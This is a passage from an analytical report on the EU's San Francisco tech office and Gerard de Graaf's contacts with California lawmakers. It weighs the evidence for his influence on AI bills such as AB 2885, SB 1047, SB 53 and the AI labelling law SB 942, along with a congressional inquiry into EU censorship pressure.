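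The main text of the February 2026 report does not name the San Francisco office, de Graaf or Smolinska, and the Democrats' rebuttal does not mention the office either. The omission from the Republican report is significant because the committee was looking for this kind of pressure and had unusually good access to evidence. It had subpoenaed ten companies, including Meta, Alphabet, X and, in November 2025, OpenAI, for their communications with foreign governments about content moderation. The companies and other organisations gave it tens of thousands of pages. If the office had regularly passed on demands to remove posts, some should have appeared in those pages, and the committee would have had strong reason to publish them.

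But the omission doesn't prove the office had no influence. The committee was investigating online speech, so it had little reason to report on conversations about app stores or AI models. Much of what it quotes comes from TikTok, and the files would not include unrecorded conversations.

Newer messages may be missing too. In March 2026, the committee wrote to ten companies, this time listing xAI, which had bought X the year before. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), the letters followed press reports that the head of DSA enforcement had told other regulators that his colleagues were switching from email to an encrypted app, often with disappearing messages. The committee told the companies to preserve such messages. In 2022, de Graaf told MLex that he and Tim Wu, President Biden's competition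 adviser, exchanged messages on Signal.

An article that the committee cites, the Stanford Review's *Stanford's Cyber Policy Center Coordinates International Internet Censorship*, does list De Graaf among the guests at a private dinner at the university on 24 September 2025. Academics and officials from the EU, Britain, Australia and Brazil attended. The leaked agenda was titled "Compliance and Enforcement in a Rapidly Evolving Landscape" and proposed working groups and closer ties between regulators, academics and technology experts.

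The student paper is openly hostile to the event and does not report anything de Graaf said there. Jim Jordan, the committee's chairman, demanded Stanford's records the following month. Public's *House Judiciary Chairman Jim Jordan Demands Stanford Turn Over Documents* quotes passages from his letter in which he said that EU officials had attended but did not name them. If the Review's guest list is correct, de Graaf was willing to discuss enforcement with foreign regulators over dinner on American soil, which is still far from carrying it out.

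On 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the X fine, the Trump administration's State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They were Thierry Breton, who had opened the San Francisco office when he was a commissioner, and four people from organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Neither de Graaf nor Smolinska was on the list.

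## Has the office shaped AI law in California?

The San Francisco office had easy access to California's legislators in 2024, and de Graaf openly advised them on three AI bills, none of which became law. The most lasting result of that work may be a one-sentence definition of artificial intelligence, but most of the definition's wording came from elsewhere.

### The meetings in Sacramento

In April 2024, de Graaf travelled to Sacramento to discuss AI with four influential Democratic lawmakers, according to CalMatters. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, Scott Wiener and Buffy Wicks had written major AI bills. Bauer-Kahan also chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, and the fourth lawmaker, Tom Umberg, chaired the Senate's judiciary committee. De Graaf said they discussed the draft bills, bias, the most advanced models, watermarking and which issues to put first. It was at least the sixth trip to Sacramento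 by EU officials in two months.

De Graaf had already testified before Bauer-Kahan's committee in February. He told its members that officials in Brussels were following their bills "very closely" and that the EU wanted to set the global standard for AI rules, as it had for privacy (Miller, 2024, *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation*). Ashkan Soltani, then head of the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy law, testified at the same hearing. CalMatters reported that the agency spoke regularly with EU officials, including de Graaf.

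The Californians wanted these contacts. Umberg said his committee's lawyers had met EU officials many times because the AI Act had just passed, the federal government had not acted and the subject was complicated. David Harris of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which campaigns for such laws, said the aim was to "learn from the Europeans, but also work with the Europeans", according to eNCA's *California looks to Europe to rein in AI*, an AFP report.

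The German Marshall Fund's *Unlocking the California Effect*, an account of a visit to Sacramento by members of the European Parliament, says the office was "instrumental" in arranging meetings with Assembly members and building relationships with senators. The fund promotes transatlantic cooperation, so it would be likely to judge the office generously. But it also noted that state executive branch staff had dealt with the office less. That was a limitation because the governor can veto any bill the legislature passes.

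By July 2024, de Graaf was "a regular in Sacramento", according to the Daily Journal's *Meet Gerard de Graaf, the EU's man in California* (2024). He was also a guest on Euractiv's podcast The Tech Brief, and the description of his episode, *Brussels boots on the ground in San Francisco*, refers to "direct" and "intensive" collaboration with legislators who had just approved an AI bill, probably Wiener's. These sources are good evidence that he had access to lawmakers, but they don't show which words in a bill, if any, came from the EU.

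### The definition of AI

De Graaf told CalMatters that his office had worked with Bauer-Kahan and Umberg on how to define AI. He said it would be "almost impossible" to bring the EU's and California's rules together if their definitions were very different.

Bauer-Kahan also had a domestic reason to want a common definition. Legislators had introduced 63 bills and resolutions mentioning AI in the 2023–24 session, and many defined it differently, according to *AB 2885* (2024), a staff analysis from her committee, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Her bill, AB 2885, gave the state a single definition. It became law on 28 September 2024, according to CalMatters' bill tracker page, *AB 2885* (2024).

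The law defines AI as an "engineered or machine-based system", with varying levels of autonomy, that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs affecting the physical or virtual world. The committee's staff traced most of this to a 2023 definition by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The word "engineered" seemed to come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April 2024, the staff proposed adding the words about autonomy to match "commonly accepted international definitions". They did not mention the EU.

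The AI Act's definition is very similar to California's, but the EU also modelled its definition on the OECD's, so the resemblance can't show that California copied the EU. In April 2024, for example, Wiener's bill described AI as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a phrase also in the AI Act, but NIST had used the same words in January 2023. Umberg also said that his committee's definition drew on federal agencies and the OECD as well as the EU.

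The office may still have helped persuade legislators to choose an international definition over one of their own. Bauer-Kahan's staff argued that AB 2885 would "help normalize the meaning of AI across global jurisdictions", and de Graaf made the same argument. Yet two months after his testimony, the three bills he was advising on still defined AI in three different ways. Bauer-Kahan's own bill on automated decisions used wording from the OECD's older, 2019 definition.

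### De Graaf's "70-80%" estimate

De Graaf told CalMatters that the three bills together were "probably at 70-80% of what we cover in the AI Act". Miller reported de Graaf's figure as about 80 percent. De Graaf did not explain how he arrived at it, so it is unclear whether he was counting topics, legal duties or something else.

| Bill | What it would have done | Closest part of the AI Act | What happened |
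|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan) | Required businesses and state agencies to assess automated decision tools for discrimination | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and public benefits | Died in the Senate in 2024 |
| SB 1047 (Wiener) | Required safety plans, yearly outside audits and a way to shut down the most expensive models | Duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
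| AB 3211 (Wicks) | Required watermarks on AI-generated images and video | Labelling duties for AI-generated content | Died in the Senate in 2024 |

The estimate is reasonable as a rough count of topics, because the bills dealt with three of the Act's main subjects, but it is much too high as a measure of the rules themselves. None of the bills included the Act's bans on social scoring or on emotion recognition at work. Unlike the Act, AB 2930 did not cover police use of AI. It also dealt mainly with discrimination, while the Act's high-risk rules include duties on safety, data quality and human oversight.

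SB 1047 was narrower still. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, plus expensive modified versions of them. *Empires of Exceptionalism*, a paper by Lee-Makiyama and Lozano from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, notes that no model had yet met those conditions. The AI Act presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that computing power and sets lighter duties for less powerful general-purpose models. The paper also notes that SB 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophes, whereas the Act covers nearly every use of AI. SB 1047 adapted its computing threshold from President Biden's executive order on AI, according to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024). In this respect, the bill followed US federal policy rather than EU law.

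The California bills went further than the Act in some respects. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and CalMatters wrote that AB 3211 could end up stricter on watermarks.

SB 1047 was the only one of the three to reach the governor. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He said it lacked an empirical basis and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", according to Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024). He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. Many of the AI Act's rules depend on that distinction, so a bill closer to the European law might have suited him better on this point.

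### The objections to the EU's role

The think tanks that criticise the office see the EU as a foreign government helping to write American law. Congress has not passed a general AI law, and most of the leading AI companies are in California, so the state's rules can affect the whole country. If EU officials help shape those rules, Americans may have to live with European policies that Congress never approved.

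The Foundation for American Innovation's *Welcome to the EU-California Anti-Tech Alliance* (2023) made an early version of this argument a week after Senator Cruz's letter to de Graaf. It called the office a symbol of an "unsettling collaboration" and said its contacts with state officials mattered more than those with executives or scholars. A year later, after SB 1047 passed the legislature, the R Street Institute's *Eurocrats plot to hobble US AI leadership on our own shores* warned that companies would get "pinched between bureaucratic claws in Brussels and Sacramento". It called for Congress to override the state's AI rules and shield companies from Europe's.

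R Street offers weak evidence that the office influenced SB 1047. It says that Wiener welcomed the office to San Francisco and later sponsored the bill, but a senator who represents the city would probably welcome any new diplomatic post. Kohler reported that Wiener also said he would be glad to see a strong federal law replace his own.

De Graaf's statements are better evidence for the critics. He told Miller that he was advising lawmakers on the three bills, and he told CalMatters that the legislature now had to "whittle the bills down to a more manageable number". That is unusually direct advice from a foreign diplomat. He was open with journalists about the meetings, but the public can't see what he told legislators in private or compare it with later drafts of the bills.

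De Graaf replied that technology is a global industry and that companies struggle when every jurisdiction has different rules. He told Miller the exchange was "a two-way street". Umberg said each side could learn from the other and regulate AI without harming innovation. Soltani added that people online often don't know whether they are dealing with a Californian, European or Asian company, so consistent protection helps them too. He also said that California law requires his agency to make its approach compatible with those of other jurisdictions, including foreign ones, where possible.

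These are good arguments for compatible rules, but they don't show how strict the rules should be. The trade association NetChoice objected to the substance of European AI law. Its general counsel told AFP that California was following Europe in trying to "ban the technology", which is a poor description of the AI Act. Adobe's general counsel was happy with the Act's risk-based approach. Shared rules are cheaper for companies to follow, but a company that dislikes European rules will not want California to adopt them just for consistency.

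### The Brussels effect in other laws

The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules beyond Europe because companies apply them worldwide or other governments copy them. It reached California before the office existed. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect in 2018, the year California passed its first general privacy law. Soltani said the GDPR had inspired his agency "at great length".

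But the GDPR's influence on other states was limited. According to the German Marshall Fund, many states that later passed privacy laws followed a Virginia model that technology companies had more influence over. The fund also credits California's privacy laws to Alastair Mactaggart, a private citizen who used ballot initiatives to get them passed.

The clearest case of EU influence on a state AI law is Colorado's act on high-risk AI, passed in May 2024. Miller reported that a working group of lawmakers from several states had heard multiple presentations from EU officials. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the Colorado bill, summed up the group's thinking as "the EU is doing it, so we can do it". The law also drew on the work of federal agencies. Miller does not say whether the presentations came from the San Francisco office, but De Graaf's staff did keep a map of the 43 states where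 legislators had introduced AI bills that year.

California's later laws also look somewhat European. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026* compares four of them with the AI Act and announces the "return of the Brussels effect". The similarities are clearest in the rules that require chatbots to identify themselves as AI and developers to publish information about their training data. The comparison is much looser for SB 53, the 2025 law on the most advanced models. For that law, *AI Trends for 2026* cites Article 67 of the Act, among others, but Article 67 sets up an advisory forum and has little to do with what developers must publish.

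Newsom signed SB 53, which replaced SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) traces the bill to a working group that Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. It also lists many changes legislators made to satisfy opponents, such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53 uses AB 2885's wording to define an AI model, so the office's work on that definition may have had a small effect on the bill.

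States also copy each other. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes SB 53 and later laws in New York and Illinois as a set that appears deliberately coordinated. California still has no equivalent of the whole AI Act. Tech Policy Press, a site that generally favours stronger regulation, judged that none of the state's new measures came close to the Act's breadth.

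### The labelling law and contact since 2025

The best evidence of recent cooperation between California and the EU concerns labels for AI-generated content. Senator Josh Becker's SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024. It requires companies with large generative AI systems to mark images, video and audio with hidden data identifying the system that made them, and to offer a free tool to check for that data.

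The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. In October 2025, Newsom signed AB 853, a bill by Wicks that moved the date to 2 August 2026 to match the AI Act, according to LexBlog, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) also attributes the delay to companies needing more time. The legislature's summary, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 853* (2025), mentions the delay but not the EU, and names CITED, Harris's group, as the bill's sponsor. Harris told AFP that he had advised officials in both California and Europe, so European ideas could have reached the bill without going through de Graaf.

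Becker said that Californian lawmakers had worked closely with the EU while developing the law so that both sets of rules could start together (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*). This account doesn't fit the 2024 version of the law, which was due to start seven months before the EU's rules. The law firm Duane Morris wrote that the two laws "were developed independently". The cooperation most likely came later, when California was changing its start date and the EU was drafting a code of practice on labelling.

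California seems to have influenced Europe as well. In a press release from Senator Josh Becker's office, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the three academics who chaired the code's working group on marking AI content said that California's law had "played an instrumental role" in helping them define and negotiate the European rules. They were in charge of drafting that part of the code, which makes the claim more credible, although people tend to be generous in press releases.

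None of these accounts mentions the San Francisco office. Becker's press release says he worked with officials helping to develop the code and with Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for digital affairs. Maxwell reported that Becker planned to hold a press conference with EU representatives in Sacramento on 3 August 2026. The four speakers Piedmont Exedra lists were Becker, Harris and two people from technology companies.

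Becker also wrote a follow-up bill, SB 1000, partly to make the law work better with international standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) attributes the changes to feedback from "stakeholders" and discusses the concerns of industry and disability groups, but does not mention the EU.

California has continued to pass AI laws despite the Trump administration's hostility to European technology rules. One 2026 bill, SB 947, bars employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or fire someone (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Newsom signed the bill that autumn (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). The GDPR has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018, but there is no public evidence that the office worked on SB 947.

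There is also no public account of de Graaf's staff meeting a California legislator in 2025 or 2026, and none of the recent events listed on the office's web page took place in Sacramento. The office may have become more cautious, since the federal government could now easily target any visible help with state laws. But the 2024 meetings became public largely because de Graaf talked to reporters about them, so he could have kept going to Sacramento without the public knowing.
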